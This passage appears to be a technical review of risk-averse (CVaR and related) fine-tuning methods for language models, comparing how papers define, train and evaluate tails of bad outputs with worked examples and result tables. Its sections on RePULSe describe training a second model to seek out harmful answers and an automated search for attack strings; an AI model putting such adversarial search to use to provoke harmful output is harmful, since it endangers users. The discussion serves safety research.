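| Reference | 20.0% | 79.0% | 1.0% | 0.585 | 0.200 | 0.585 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 29.4% | 70.4% | 0.2% | 0.644 | 0.440 | 0.615 |
| Output tail, penalty outside | 20.2% | 79.8% | almost 0 | 0.601 | 0.500 | 0.591 |

Ordinary RLHF still gives the wrong dose about once in 500 answers. For the output tail, the threshold is 0.5, so the wrong dose has a shortfall of 1.5. This shortfall divided by αβ is 30, and the factor e⁻³⁰ reduces the frequency of the wrong dose to about one answer in a quadrillion. The two correct answers stay in their original ratio of 20 to 79, so the explanation becomes hardly more common. Compared with ordinary RLHF, the tail rises by 0.06 and the mean falls by 0.04.

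Ignoring differences above the threshold can also make the best policy change abruptly. If the share of the best answer rose from 20 to 90 per cent, the tail would still be 0.5, because answers without an explanation would still fill the worst 5 per cent. The tail improves only when those answers make up less than 5 per cent of the total. In the example, such a large change is worth its penalty only if β is below about 0.31. As β falls below that value, the best policy for the output tail jumps from giving the best answer 20 per cent of the time to giving it almost every time. Ordinary RLHF has no such jump, and gives the best answer 56 per cent of the time at the same β.

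Training in small steps would probably miss the better policy, because each step towards it adds to the penalty without changing the tail. This resembles the tail barriers that Greenberg and colleagues found with tied scores.

### The penalty inside the tail

Liu and colleagues put the penalty inside. They give each output a penalised reward,

G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

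then take CVaR over the outputs for each prompt and average over prompts. An output's rank now depends on its score and on how much training has changed its probability. Making an output rarer than it was under the reference makes the logarithm negative, which raises its penalised reward.

Under ordinary RLHF in the painkiller example, all three answers end up with the same penalised reward, 0.615. The wrong dose falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent of answers, which adds 1.615 to its score of −1. The best answer rises from 20 to 29.4 per cent, which subtracts 0.385 from its score of 1. The middle answer becomes slightly rarer, which adds a smaller amount to its score.

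This is no coincidence. Rearranging the formula for the ordinary RLHF solution gives

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = β · log C(x)

for every output y. All outputs to a prompt tie, so the average over the worst fraction α equals the average over all of them. No other policy can have a higher tail, because a tail is never above the average and the ordinary solution already has the highest average. The ordinary RLHF solution is therefore the best unrestricted policy at every α. This argument follows from the definitions and is not a result that Liu and colleagues prove.

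The ordinary solution is also the only optimal policy. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy's average penalised reward equals a constant minus β times its KL divergence from the ordinary solution, so any other policy has a lower average and a lower tail. With the prompt tail and the penalty inside it, more than one policy could be optimal, because policies could differ on prompts outside the tail without lowering the objective.

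Pooling all prompts does not change the conclusion. The pooled tail of penalised rewards is never above the prompt tail, and the ordinary solution has the highest possible prompt tail. Under that solution, all outputs to a prompt have the same penalised reward, so its pooled tail equals its prompt tail and is also the highest possible.

Liu and colleagues' theory allows the best achievable value to change with α. In one of their hypothetical examples, the best answer to a prompt is safe at a strict setting, balanced at a middle setting, and unsafe at a loose one. Their objective cannot produce this pattern for an unrestricted policy, because the best achievable value and the best policy are the same at every setting.

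As with the prompt tail, α can still matter because a real network's limits and short training can keep the penalised rewards from all being equal. A smaller α then gives more weight to the low-ranked outputs.

Liu and colleagues sample with a "top p" of 0.9 during training. At each step, this setting discards the least likely tokens, which together have up to a tenth of the probability. Some of the rarest answers therefore never appear in training, and the samples do not quite come from the distribution in the formula.

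### One model with an adjustable tail

Liu and colleagues want a developer to be able to choose α when using a model, without training a new one for each level. A medical application could use a small α and a story-writing application a larger one. Their policy takes α as a second input alongside the prompt. Each round of training has five steps:

1. draw eight prompts, and give each an α of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9;
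2. sample 32 outputs for each prompt from the policy at that α;
3. predict a threshold η for each prompt and α with a small separate network;
4. compute each output's penalised reward G and the quantity η − (η − G)+/α;
5. adjust the threshold network and the policy to raise the average of that quantity.

The fifth step moves each threshold towards the α-quantile. Liu and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the method approaches a point where small changes bring no improvement, but they do not prove that this point is the best policy.

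They compared three ways of telling the policy which α to use. One writes α in the prompt as text, and the other two use it to adjust some of the model's weights. Adjusting weights worked better. Their main version adds five sets of small corrections to the attention layers, and a small extra network mixes them according to α. For Pythia-70M, this increases the number of parameters by about 1 per cent.

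The experiments covered three tasks: continuing film reviews positively, continuing text without toxicity, and answering requests without causing harm. An automatic classifier or cost model scored each output. For testing, Liu and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per prompt and averaged the lowest scores, leaving out the KL penalty. The table gives some of the results for Pythia-70M at two levels not used in training. The fixed models come from Chaudhary and colleagues' earlier method, which needs a separate model for each α.

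| Model | Harm, α = 0.2 | Harm, α = 0.8 | Film, α = 0.2 | Film, α = 0.8 | Toxicity, α = 0.2 | Toxicity, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.460 | −0.400 |
| Fixed, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Fixed, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

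The table gives little evidence that adjusting α is useful, although the adjustable model does well in every column. On harm and toxicity, the fixed model trained at α = 0.1 almost matches it at both levels, and the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. That fixed model beats the one trained at 0.9 even when α is 0.8, so on these tasks a developer could train once at a small α and lose almost nothing.

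Only the film reviews show a real trade-off, and those figures are questionable. For the fixed model trained at α = 0.9, Liu and colleagues report an average score of 0.69 over the worst 60 per cent of outputs and 0.89 over the worst 80 per cent. The outputs between those two cutoffs would then have to average (0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69)/0.2, or 1.49. The score is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the two averages cannot describe the same set of outputs. The film scores also varied greatly between training runs, with standard deviations of around 0.25.

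A better test evaluates the outputs at a fixed level and changes only the α that the model receives. Liu and colleagues report that the worst outputs then change smoothly and mostly in one direction, which shows that the model responds to α. The best unrestricted policy would not respond to α, so the effect must come from the network's limits, the sampling or unfinished training.

The value of β also suggests that training was unfinished. Liu and colleagues use β = 0.05, so under the ordinary RLHF solution, a half-point difference in reward changes the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With such a small penalty, nearly all of a fully trained policy's film reviews should score close to the top, but the adjustable model's worst fifth still averages 0.67.

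Another experiment reduced the five sets of corrections to one. The mixing weights must add up to one, so a single set always has full weight and the model cannot respond to α. On the harm task, its results fell to 7.34 at α = 0.2 and 8.68 at α = 0.8. But it also had only a fifth as many trainable parameters. The model trained at α = 0.1 cannot respond to α either, yet its results were strong, which suggests that the loss of parameters explains much of the difference.

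Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model, Gemma 4, to judge safety. On the harm task at α = 0.2, it rated the best of the five fixed models safer than the adjustable one in 41.5 per cent of comparisons. A fixed model trained at that same α won 56.4 per cent. They report similar overall patterns for Pythia-2.8B on all three tasks and for Llama-3.1-8B on harm.

### Searching for the bad answers

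Bad answers still become hard to find under a tail objective. In the painkiller example, ordinary RLHF reduces the frequency of the wrong dose to 0.2 per cent, after which a set of 32 samples usually contains none. Such a set provides no direct training signal to make the wrong dose rarer.

Zhao and colleagues train a second language model to find such answers. Their method, RePULSe, aims the second model at a target distribution that favours outputs with low scores:

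target(y | x) = π(y | x) · exp( −b · r(x, y) ) / Z(x),

where b is a positive number and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor π(y | x) keeps the search on answers the main model might actually give. With b = 5, the wrong dose makes up 83 per cent of the target, although the main model gives it only 0.2 per cent of the time.

At each step, the method:

1. samples outputs from the second model and weights them to correct for its distance from the target;
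2. uses them to move the second model closer to the target;
3. samples outputs from the main model for an ordinary reinforcement learning update;
4. adds to that update a push that lowers the main model's probability of the weighted bad outputs.

The target changes as the main model changes. Once one kind of bad answer becomes rare enough, the search moves to other kinds that are now more likely.

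RePULSe has no quantile, so it does not optimise CVaR, but it does have a well-defined objective. Differentiating log Z(x) gives exactly the push in step 4. If λ is the weight on that push, then with perfect sampling the method maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · log E[ exp( −b · r(x, y) ) ]

for each prompt, minus any KL penalty. The second term is a multiple of the cautious average that *DARC* applies to raters, here applied to outputs. Every prompt contributes its own low scores, including prompts that the model handles well, as in the output tail.

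Unlike the output tail alone, this objective still rewards improvements among good answers. In the painkiller example with λ = 0.1 and b = 5, the solution gives the best answer 32.2 per cent of the time, the middle one 67.8 per cent, and the wrong dose almost never. Its mean is 0.661 and its output tail is 0.5. Its mean minus the KL penalty is 0.611, compared with 0.591 for the output tail alone and 0.615 for ordinary RLHF, so removing the wrong dose lowers this value by only 0.004 in this example.

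Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF already has the highest possible average reward after the penalty, so any policy that produces fewer bad outputs must have a lower average. They therefore judge methods by the trade-off between this average and how often bad outputs occur.

The first RePULSe experiment was small enough that the result could be calculated exactly. DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with two tokens, and a completion was bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. Without a KL penalty, standard methods quickly reduced the probability of a bad completion and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it, to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

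Two further experiments used 20,000 prompts, some of them written to provoke harmful answers. SmolLM-135M generated up to 20 tokens per answer, and Llama-3.2-1B up to 100. Zhao and colleagues pooled the answers to all test prompts and counted an answer as bad if the reward model scored it below a low cut-off. RePULSe gave a better trade-off with Llama, and with SmolLM when the share of bad answers was low. It did so even though its main model received half as many updates, to offset the compute used by the second model.

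RePULSe also appeared to lower the success rate of attacks on the models, though the test covered only ten prompts. Zhao and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of text that provoke bad answers when added to a prompt. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 1,000 samples was bad.

These results come from small models with short answers. The same reward model was used in training and to define a bad answer, so the experiments do not show whether people would see the same improvement. RePULSe's advantage also depended on training for long enough. With a weaker KL penalty, standard methods given twice as many passes through the data were still far ahead of it. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake them with much more training, but lacked the computing power to check.

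A better main model could make the search harder, since the second model learns little if it rarely finds a bad answer. If the search succeeds, the second model becomes good at producing harmful text. Zhao and colleagues warn that such a model, if capable, could do serious damage if somebody stole or released it.

### A tail at every token

Zhang and colleagues measure risk at each token, not over whole answers. Their method, risk-aware direct preference optimisation (Ra-DPO), adds a measure of drift to the DPO loss. Drift is the distance between the trained model and the reference, and for an answer y it is

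Σ over t of Φ{ log( π_ref(z | x, earlier tokens of y) / π(z | x, earlier tokens of y) ) }.

At each position t, z is a possible next token drawn from the reference, and Φ is a risk measure such as CVaR. If Φ were the plain average, each term would be the KL divergence of the reference from the trained model at that position.

DPO's loss falls as training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The first version of Ra-DPO adds β times the preferred answer's drift to this relative increase and subtracts β times the rejected answer's drift. Its loss therefore falls when the rejected answer's drift shrinks, but also when the preferred answer's drift grows.

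Zhang and colleagues tested Ra-DPO on film reviews, Anthropic's HH dialogues and AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. They report that it balances preference performance and drift better than earlier methods.

Zhang and colleagues are reasonably concerned that a model may lose abilities as it drifts from the reference, but this is a different risk from the output tail. A model that never drifts still makes all the reference's mistakes. In the painkiller example, it would go on giving the wrong dose 1 per cent of the time, and its output tail would be 0.2, the lowest in the table.

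Even when a per-token tail uses scores, it can give a different result from a tail over whole answers, because it is a nested tail. For example, suppose two models each write a dose as two tokens, both of which must be right. The first model gets the first token wrong 19 per cent of the time and always gets the second right. The second model gets each token wrong independently 10 per cent of the time, so it also fails on 19 per cent of answers.

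At α = 0.2, both models have a CVaR of 0.05 over whole answers, because failures make up 19 of the worst 20 percentage points. Applying CVaR to each token in turn, at the same α, also gives 0.05 for the first model but gives 0.25 for the second. When the second model's first token is right, half of the worst fifth of its second tokens are wrong, so a right first token has a value of 0.5. The worst fifth of first tokens is then half wrong tokens, with a value of 0, and half right ones, with a value of 0.5, which average to 0.25. The per-token CVaR gives the second model a higher value only because its errors are spread over two tokens.

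A per-token tail can be much too harsh on long answers. If an answer has 100 places where a small error can occur, each with an independent 5 per cent chance, the worst tenth of answers contain about 9 errors on average. Applying a tail at α = 0.1 to each place gives half an error per place, or 50 in all, because it adds up the worst tenth of outcomes at every place as if they all occurred in the same answer.

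A limit on drift at each token also limits drift over whole answers, but this limit loosens quickly as answers get longer. If training can make each token at most 1 per cent more likely than under the reference, a 500-token answer can still become 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, times as likely.

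## Where papers state one tail and train or measure another

Research on tail training usually involves a tail in three places: the formula for the objective, the algorithm that trains the model, and the evaluation. These can be three different tails, even when all of them go by the name CVaR. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. What does the formula rank?
2. What does the algorithm sort?
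3. How many outputs does it draw for each prompt?
4. What does the evaluation rank?

The number of outputs matters because an algorithm that draws one answer per prompt has nothing to rank within that prompt.

The table lists the answers to these questions for four methods. Chaudhary et al. and Liu et al. both add CVaR to RLHF. Horwitz et al. treat training as a contest between answers. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang et al., 2025) trains models on problems whose answers a program can check.

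| Authors | Formula ranks | Algorithm sorts | Outputs per prompt | Evaluation ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | All prompt-and-answer cases together | All cases in a batch | 1 | Prompts, by the score of their own text |
| Liu and colleagues | Outputs for each prompt | Outputs for each prompt, against a learned threshold | 32 | Outputs for each prompt |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Rival answers that each answer meets | Rival answers | Several | Prompts, by win rate |
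| Ren and colleagues | Bundles of answered questions | Bundles | Several | Mostly nothing: averages |

### One answer per prompt, sorted in one heap

Chaudhary and colleagues want to prevent rare harmful outputs, and they also want training to focus on hazardous prompts. Those are different failures, and their formula covers both. It maximises

E[ R(τ) | R(τ) ≤ the α-quantile of R ],

where τ is a trajectory, meaning a prompt followed by a completion, and R(τ) is its score. Each trajectory counts as one case, so this is a pooled tail over prompts and outputs. Users play no part, because one automatic classifier supplies all the scores.

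Each training step of their method, risk-averse RLHF, does the following:

1. draw 128 prompts, and sample one completion for each;
2. score every completion with the reward model;
3. keep the completions with the lowest scores;
4. update the policy, the KL weight β and the critic (a network that predicts scores) using only those.

Chaudhary and colleagues narrow the tail gradually, an idea they take from Greenberg and colleagues, because a policy trained only on failures from the start may never learn how to succeed. In the film review task, with α = 0.4, the first 30 steps use all 128 completions. The number then falls steadily and reaches 52 only at step 185 of 194. Averaged over the whole run, training uses the worst 73 per cent of completions rather than the stated 40 per cent.

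The update also departs from the formula. The usual gradient for CVaR multiplies each tail case by its score minus the quantile. That number is never positive, so training only pushes tail answers down, and pushes hardest on the worst. In the implementation, PPO instead centres the advantages of the completions it keeps, so some are positive. Take the ten scores 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 with α = 0.4. The tail holds 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the usual multipliers are −4, −3, −1 and 0. Centring on the tail's average of 3 gives −2, −1, 1 and 2, so training now encourages the answers that scored 4 and 5. (The critic would change the exact numbers.)

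This makes the method resemble ordinary RLHF on selected difficult cases. It is a sensible way to improve on hard prompts, where even the best available answer may score poorly, but a less direct way to remove rare bad samples from prompts the model usually handles well.

### Results on prompts that start badly

The experiments mainly used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on three tasks. The model had to write positive continuations of film reviews and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia discussion comments (the Jigsaw data) and web text (RealToxicityPrompts). The table gives average scores on each task's tail prompts, with standard deviations over three training runs.

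| Model | Film reviews | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuned on good examples | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 ± 0.37 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.56 ± 0.08 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 ± 0.51 | 2.06 ± 0.06 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The improvement over ordinary RLHF is clear on both toxicity tasks but less certain on film reviews, where results varied widely between runs. Chaudhary and colleagues also trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on film reviews and got a tail score of −1.11, against −1.51 for ordinary RLHF, but this was a single run that covered 70 per cent of the training data.

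These "tail" scores are the average scores of the model's completions of tail prompts, not the CVaR in the formula. Chaudhary and colleagues chose those prompts by scoring each prompt's text before the model had written anything. For film reviews, the tail consists of prompts that score −2.5 or lower, such as the opening of a scathing review.

The prompt tail ranks prompts by how well the model answers them, so this set is not quite the prompt tail either. A mild opening that the model regularly turns into an insult belongs in the prompt tail but would not be in this set. The average over any fixed set of prompts is at or above the prompt tail of the same size, which is at or above the pooled tail. The evaluation can therefore improve while the quantity in the formula stays the same.

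For these tasks, the mismatch may not matter much. Before training, GPT-2's completions of the tail film prompts averaged −2.61, about as low as the prompts themselves, which suggests that most of the difficulty comes from the prompt. If so, hard prompts would make up most of the pooled tail. This would not hold for the painkiller question, where the prompt looks harmless and the bad answer arises by chance during sampling.

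Risk-averse training also raised the average over all prompts, from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J and from 4.29 to 4.58 for GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts. A tail objective would normally reduce the average. One possible explanation is that the risk-averse models moved further from the reference policy. On film reviews, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76, but it also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6, so the model became worse at predicting real positive reviews. Chaudhary and colleagues likewise attribute higher perplexity to more aggressive changes. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the worst cases.

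### The same method restated as an output tail

Liu and colleagues describe the objective of risk-averse RLHF as

E over x of { CVaR over y of G(x, y) },

where G is the reward minus the KL penalty. This is their own objective for a fixed α, and it is an output tail. Later in the same paper, they describe the earlier algorithm correctly, as ranking sampled trajectories by reward.

The algorithm could not estimate this output tail from its own data. When a prompt has only one sampled answer, that answer is the worst fraction α of its answers for any α, so averaging over prompts gives the ordinary mean. The algorithm gets a tail only by comparing answers to different prompts.

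Model A always fails on 1 per cent of prompts, and model B fails on 1 per cent of samples for every prompt. Suppose the evaluation consists of the prompts model A fails, and a developer completely repairs one of the two models. At α = 1%, the three quantities give very different measures of how much each repair helps.

| Quantity | Gain from repairing A | Gain from repairing B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled tail, as in the original formula | 1 | 1 |
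| Output tail, as in the restatement | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average over the hard prompts, as in the original evaluation | 1 | 0.01 |

The restatement suggests that risk-averse RLHF would barely help with hard prompts, but that is where Chaudhary and colleagues report their gains.

The restatement also subtracts the KL penalty before determining which completions are in the tail. Chaudhary and colleagues describe their aim in similar terms, but their algorithm ranks completions by the reward model's score alone and subtracts the penalty only during the update. A completion that earns a high reward by drifting far from the reference model could therefore be in the tail under the restated formula, while the algorithm would discard it because of its high reward.

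For their own method, Liu and colleagues rank the outputs for each prompt both in training and in the CVaR they report. They also used the official code for risk-averse RLHF as a baseline, so their results show how models trained on a pooled tail perform on an output tail, which Chaudhary and colleagues did not test. On the harm task, the worst fifth of answers scored much higher after training at α = 0.1 than at α = 0.9, so focusing on a smaller pooled tail improved the output tail too. This is the best evidence in either paper that pooled training can reduce bad samples as well as help with hard prompts.

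The baseline is less useful for comparing algorithms. Liu and colleagues also trained their own method separately at each α, and it usually beat risk-averse RLHF at the same level. They suggest that keeping only the lowest-scoring samples works less well than their gradient-based method. But the two methods also optimise different tails and draw different numbers of answers per prompt (32 versus one), and the evaluation uses the tail that Liu and colleagues' method was built to improve.

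### Four places to put the risk

Horwitz and colleagues are unusually explicit about which random draw a risk measure covers. They build on Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward with a preference model that gives the probability that people prefer an answer y to a rival answer y″. This method trains the policy to produce answers that are preferred to an opponent's, and in practice the opponent is a copy of the policy.

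They list four places where a risk measure can replace an average: prompts, the pairs of responses sampled for the training loss, groups such as annotators or types of harm, and the opponent's responses. Groups and opponents affect W(y | x), the risk-adjusted rate at which answer y wins. The solution has the same form as in RLHF, with W as the reward:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( W(y | x) / β ) / C(x).

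Risk over groups or opponents changes W, so it changes the solution. Risk over prompts or response pairs does not, for a reason that the training loss makes clear. For a pair of answers y and y′, the loss is

( h(y) − h(y′) − [ W(y) − W(y′) ] / β )², where h(y) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

With the opponent's responses held fixed, an unrestricted policy can make this loss zero for every pair and every prompt at once, so putting more weight on the largest losses then makes no difference. As with the prompt tail when the KL penalty is inside, such weighting matters only during training or when the network cannot fit everything.

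Risk over response pairs ranks errors in the policy's relative probabilities, so it differs from risk over the output tail, although both involve sampled answers. The loss doesn't depend on answer quality alone. It can be high for two excellent answers if the policy favours one of them too strongly, and a pair that includes a dangerously wrong dose has zero loss if the policy has already made that dose rarer by exactly the amount the formula requires.

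Risk over groups is ambiguous in a different way. It is part of W, which has a separate value for each output, so it ranks groups separately for each output. In the gardening example, ranking groups this way favoured the general guide, while the user tail favoured the coin toss.

### What a tail over opponents protects against

The main experiments of Horwitz and colleagues put the risk on the opponent's responses. With CVaR, the quantity becomes

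E over y of { CVaR over y″ of P(y beats y″) }.

The paper's general definition of a risk measure is inconsistent, because it requires the measure to fall when outcomes improve but to rise when every outcome rises by a constant. The worked example shows that the lower tail is intended, since CVaR there averages the lowest win probabilities.

A given answer has its lowest win probabilities against the rivals that are hardest to beat. The opponent is a copy of the policy, so this tail usually contains the policy's best answers, not the worst ones found in the output tail. The objective still takes a plain average over the policy's own answer y, the one a user would receive.

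In the painkiller question, the three answers score 1, 0.5 and −1, and the opponent gives them 20, 79 and 1 per cent of the time. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best answer wins 60 per cent of the time and the wrong dose 17 per cent, averaged over the opponent's answers, a gap of 43 points. At α = 0.05, the win rates are measured against only the opponent's best answers and fall to 50 and 12 per cent. The gap shrinks to 38 points, so the tail objective discourages the wrong dose slightly less than the average does.

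Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with a higher reward has a higher chance of beating any given rival, so risk over opponents changes the distances between answers but never their order. When preferences are less regular, it can change the order, favouring answers that have a reasonable chance against every rival. Suppose one answer beats every rival 55 per cent of the time, while another always beats 60 per cent of rivals and always loses to the rest. The second has the higher average win rate, 60 per cent, but its average against the hardest half of its rivals (α = 0.5) is 20 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the first.

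A tail over rival answers does not protect a minority of users. Horwitz and colleagues argue that averaging hides the difference between an answer that divides people and one that everybody finds acceptable, but the preference model has already averaged over people. If both answers win half of their comparisons against every rival, a tail over rivals scores both at 50 per cent. Distinguishing them requires measuring risk over annotators.

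### Trained on rivals, measured on prompts

Horwitz and colleagues trained language models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. In the evaluation, an answer won only if a judge model picked it over the opponent's and a cost model rated it safer. Opponents included the starting model at five levels of randomness and three unrelated models. The researchers calculated a win rate for each prompt and averaged the lowest ones, so the tail they measured is over prompts.

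The table shows the average percentage win rate on the worst 12.5 per cent of 100 prompts. "Conflict" prompts involve a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and the last two columns cover prompts with severe and mild safety problems. The entropic measure is the same kind of cautious average that DARC applies to raters.

| Risk over opponents in training | Random prompts | Conflict | Severe | Mild |
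|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
| Entropic, more cautious setting | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.125 | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

Horwitz and colleagues highlight a gain from 27.1 to 37.1 per cent, which came from a model trained with entropic risk. Each figure rests on only twelve or thirteen prompts, and the ranges overlap widely. The models trained with CVaR did slightly worse on severe and mild safety problems than the model trained on the plain average. The CVaR model trained at α = 0.125, the level used in the evaluation, did worse on random prompts than the one trained at 0.25. This is less surprising given that α sets a tail of rivals in training and a tail of prompts in the evaluation.

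Other results suggest that the tail did improve by more than the average. On random prompts, the win rate over the worst quarter rose from 56 per cent of the overall win rate with plain training to 62 per cent with entropic risk. But steadier answers could also produce this pattern. Suppose every prompt has a true win rate of 50 per cent and gets eight independent comparisons. The worst eighth of prompts would then average about 21 per cent by luck alone. A model whose results vary less would appear to have a better prompt tail even if no prompt had become easier for it. Horwitz and colleagues do report that risk-averse training made results less variable.

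Their comparison with "group" training also changes what is drawn at random between the formula and the experiment. In the formula, groups are part of W and change the solution. In the experiment, the groups are levels of harm severity, and the method gives more weight to training prompts from some levels. This is risk over prompts, which by their own analysis doesn't change the solution for each prompt. This version performed slightly worse than the models trained on opponent risk, but the result provides little evidence about protecting groups of annotators.

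### Bundles of questions

Ren and colleagues want a model to work on questions it has not mastered and to explore rare lines of reasoning that ordinary training neglects. The first aim concerns prompts and the second concerns outputs.

Their objective divides scores into three ranges. Scores below the 0.2-quantile get extra weight, those between the 0.2- and 0.8-quantiles get normal weight, and those above get none. A single answer scores only 0 or 1, which gives very little to rank, so they combine questions into bundles. Each training step works as follows:

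1. draw five questions, and sample several answers to each;
2. shuffle the answers into bundles, with one answer to each question in every bundle;
3. count the correct answers in each bundle, from 0 to 5;
4. compare these counts with running estimates of the two quantiles;
5. give every answer in a bundle the same advantage, based on the bundle's count.

All the bundles in one step contain the same questions, so they differ only in the sampled answers. But the running quantiles carry over from earlier steps, so five hard questions can put every bundle from that step in the tail. The tail of bundle scores therefore pools hard questions with unlucky answers.

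Bundling also makes the whole distribution of bundle scores depend only on the model's average accuracy over all questions. This is because the formula draws the questions independently, so each of the five answers is correct with a probability equal to that average. Suppose one model always fails on a fifth of questions, and another fails on a fifth of its attempts at every question. For both, 33 per cent of bundles have five correct answers, 41 per cent have four, and the lowest fifth of bundles averages 2.7 correct answers.

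Any objective based on bundle scores is therefore a function of average accuracy. This one increases with average accuracy, so its best policy is the same as for ordinary training. It rewards an accuracy gain on hard questions no more than an equal gain on easy ones. Ren and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formula for pass/fail scores.

Bundling does remove the tail barrier. At α = 0.2, the CVaR over single answers is 0 for both a model with 70 per cent accuracy and one with 75 per cent. Over bundles of five answers, the mean number correct in the lowest fifth of bundles rises from 2.0 for the first model to 2.4 for the second.

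Ren and colleagues also argue that bundling helps with questions on which every sampled answer fails. GRPO gives those answers an advantage of zero, while bundling usually gives them a nonzero one. But if all the model's possible answers to a question are wrong, that advantage depends only on the other four questions in the bundle, not on which wrong answer the model gave, so the updates for that question cancel out on average.

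The measured improvements are still substantial. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.7 per cent single-try accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.4 for GRPO and 43.9 for DAPO, the best of the other methods. On two simpler benchmarks, accuracy was 65.8 per cent with single questions, 68.3 with bundles of five and 66.7 with bundles of ten.

These figures are averages over questions, not tails. Ren and colleagues also report how often at least one of 8 or 16 tries is correct. That measure suits their aim of finding new lines of reasoning, but it depends on a model's best answers to each question, so it is closer to the opposite of an output tail.

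The improvements probably come from how training proceeds. The method's advantages are all zero or negative, so it mostly discourages answers from weak bundles and seldom reinforces what the model already does. Ren and colleagues found that the model's answers stayed more varied than under GRPO. When they reversed the objective to favour high-scoring bundles, variety collapsed and accuracy on one benchmark rose from 52 to only 54 per cent, compared with 56 under the original objective. Both objectives are functions of average accuracy, so a difference in the ideal policy cannot explain that gap.

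In one apparent exception, average reward during training was almost the same as under GRPO, but measures of the lower tail were clearly better. If those measures rank independent bundles, equal averages should give equal tails, so some of the gap must come from how the researchers estimated the tails. If they rank questions by accuracy, the gap is evidence of progress on hard questions. Reporting each question's accuracy before and after training would show whether accuracy on hard questions improved.

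### The case for pooling

A developer may have good reason to train on a pooled tail. If its value is high, the prompt, user and output tails at the same α must be at least as high, so a developer who doesn't know which kind of failure to expect gets some protection against each. The baseline results from Liu and colleagues suggest this can work in practice.

The guarantee covers users only if the scores come from individual users. Chaudhary and colleagues use a classifier that gives each text one score, so a completion that offends a small group can get the same score as one that offends nobody. Their pooled tail can cover hard prompts and bad samples, but it doesn't cover users whose reactions the scores leave out.

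A pooled tail also cannot show which kind of failure training has fixed, or whether another kind has become worse. Suppose that after more training, model B always fails on 0.5 per cent of prompts and never fails on the rest. At α = 1%, the pooled tail rises from 0 to 0.5 and the output tail from 0 to 0.995, while the prompt tail falls from 0.99 to 0.5. The guarantee still holds, since no tail is below 0.5. But people who send the failing prompts now never get a good answer, whereas before they got one 99 times in 100.

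## What data each tail needs

A developer can compute a pooled tail from a plain list of scores. The other tails also require a record of which scores share a prompt, a user or an output, and enough scores for each one to average out the remaining randomness.

### Two outputs per prompt

A developer who scores only one output per prompt cannot tell models A and B apart from the scores alone, however many prompts they add. Each score has a 1 per cent chance of being 0, independently of the others, whether the failures come from 1 per cent of prompts (A) or 1 per cent of samples (B). The developer could distinguish the models only if the text of the prompts showed which ones were alike. Chaudhary and colleagues' training batches also contain only one completion per prompt.

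A second output for each prompt helps distinguish A from B. Both outputs fail on 1 per cent of prompts under A, but on only 0.01 per cent under B. With 500 prompts, the chance of at least one double failure is 99 per cent under A and 5 per cent under B. Pairs with one failure and one success also help distinguish them, because they occur on about 2 per cent of prompts under B and never under A.

If p is a prompt's failure rate, the share of double failures is the average of p². Subtracting the square of the overall failure rate leaves the variance of p across prompts, which is zero for B. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) studies the general problem as one of many coins with different unknown biases. With t tosses of each coin, one can estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ.

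Two outputs per prompt may not be enough to determine the tail. Suppose one model fails half the time on 2 per cent of prompts and never on the rest. Another always fails on 0.5 per cent of prompts and fails on 0.5 per cent of samples for the rest. Each model fails about 1 per cent of the time overall, and for each, both outputs fail on about 0.5 per cent of prompts. But at α = 0.5%, the prompt tail is 0.5 for the first model and 0 for the second. A third output distinguishes the models, because all three outputs fail on 0.25 per cent of prompts for the first and about 0.5 per cent for the second.

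### Repeated ratings and repeated raters

Data on users needs two kinds of repeated ratings. Model C always fails the same 1 per cent of users, but a flawless model can produce identical overall scores if its users click the wrong button 1 per cent of the time. The table shows how often two ratings are both 0, depending on what they share.

| The two ratings share | A: hard prompts | B: bad samples | C: neglected users | Wrong clicks |
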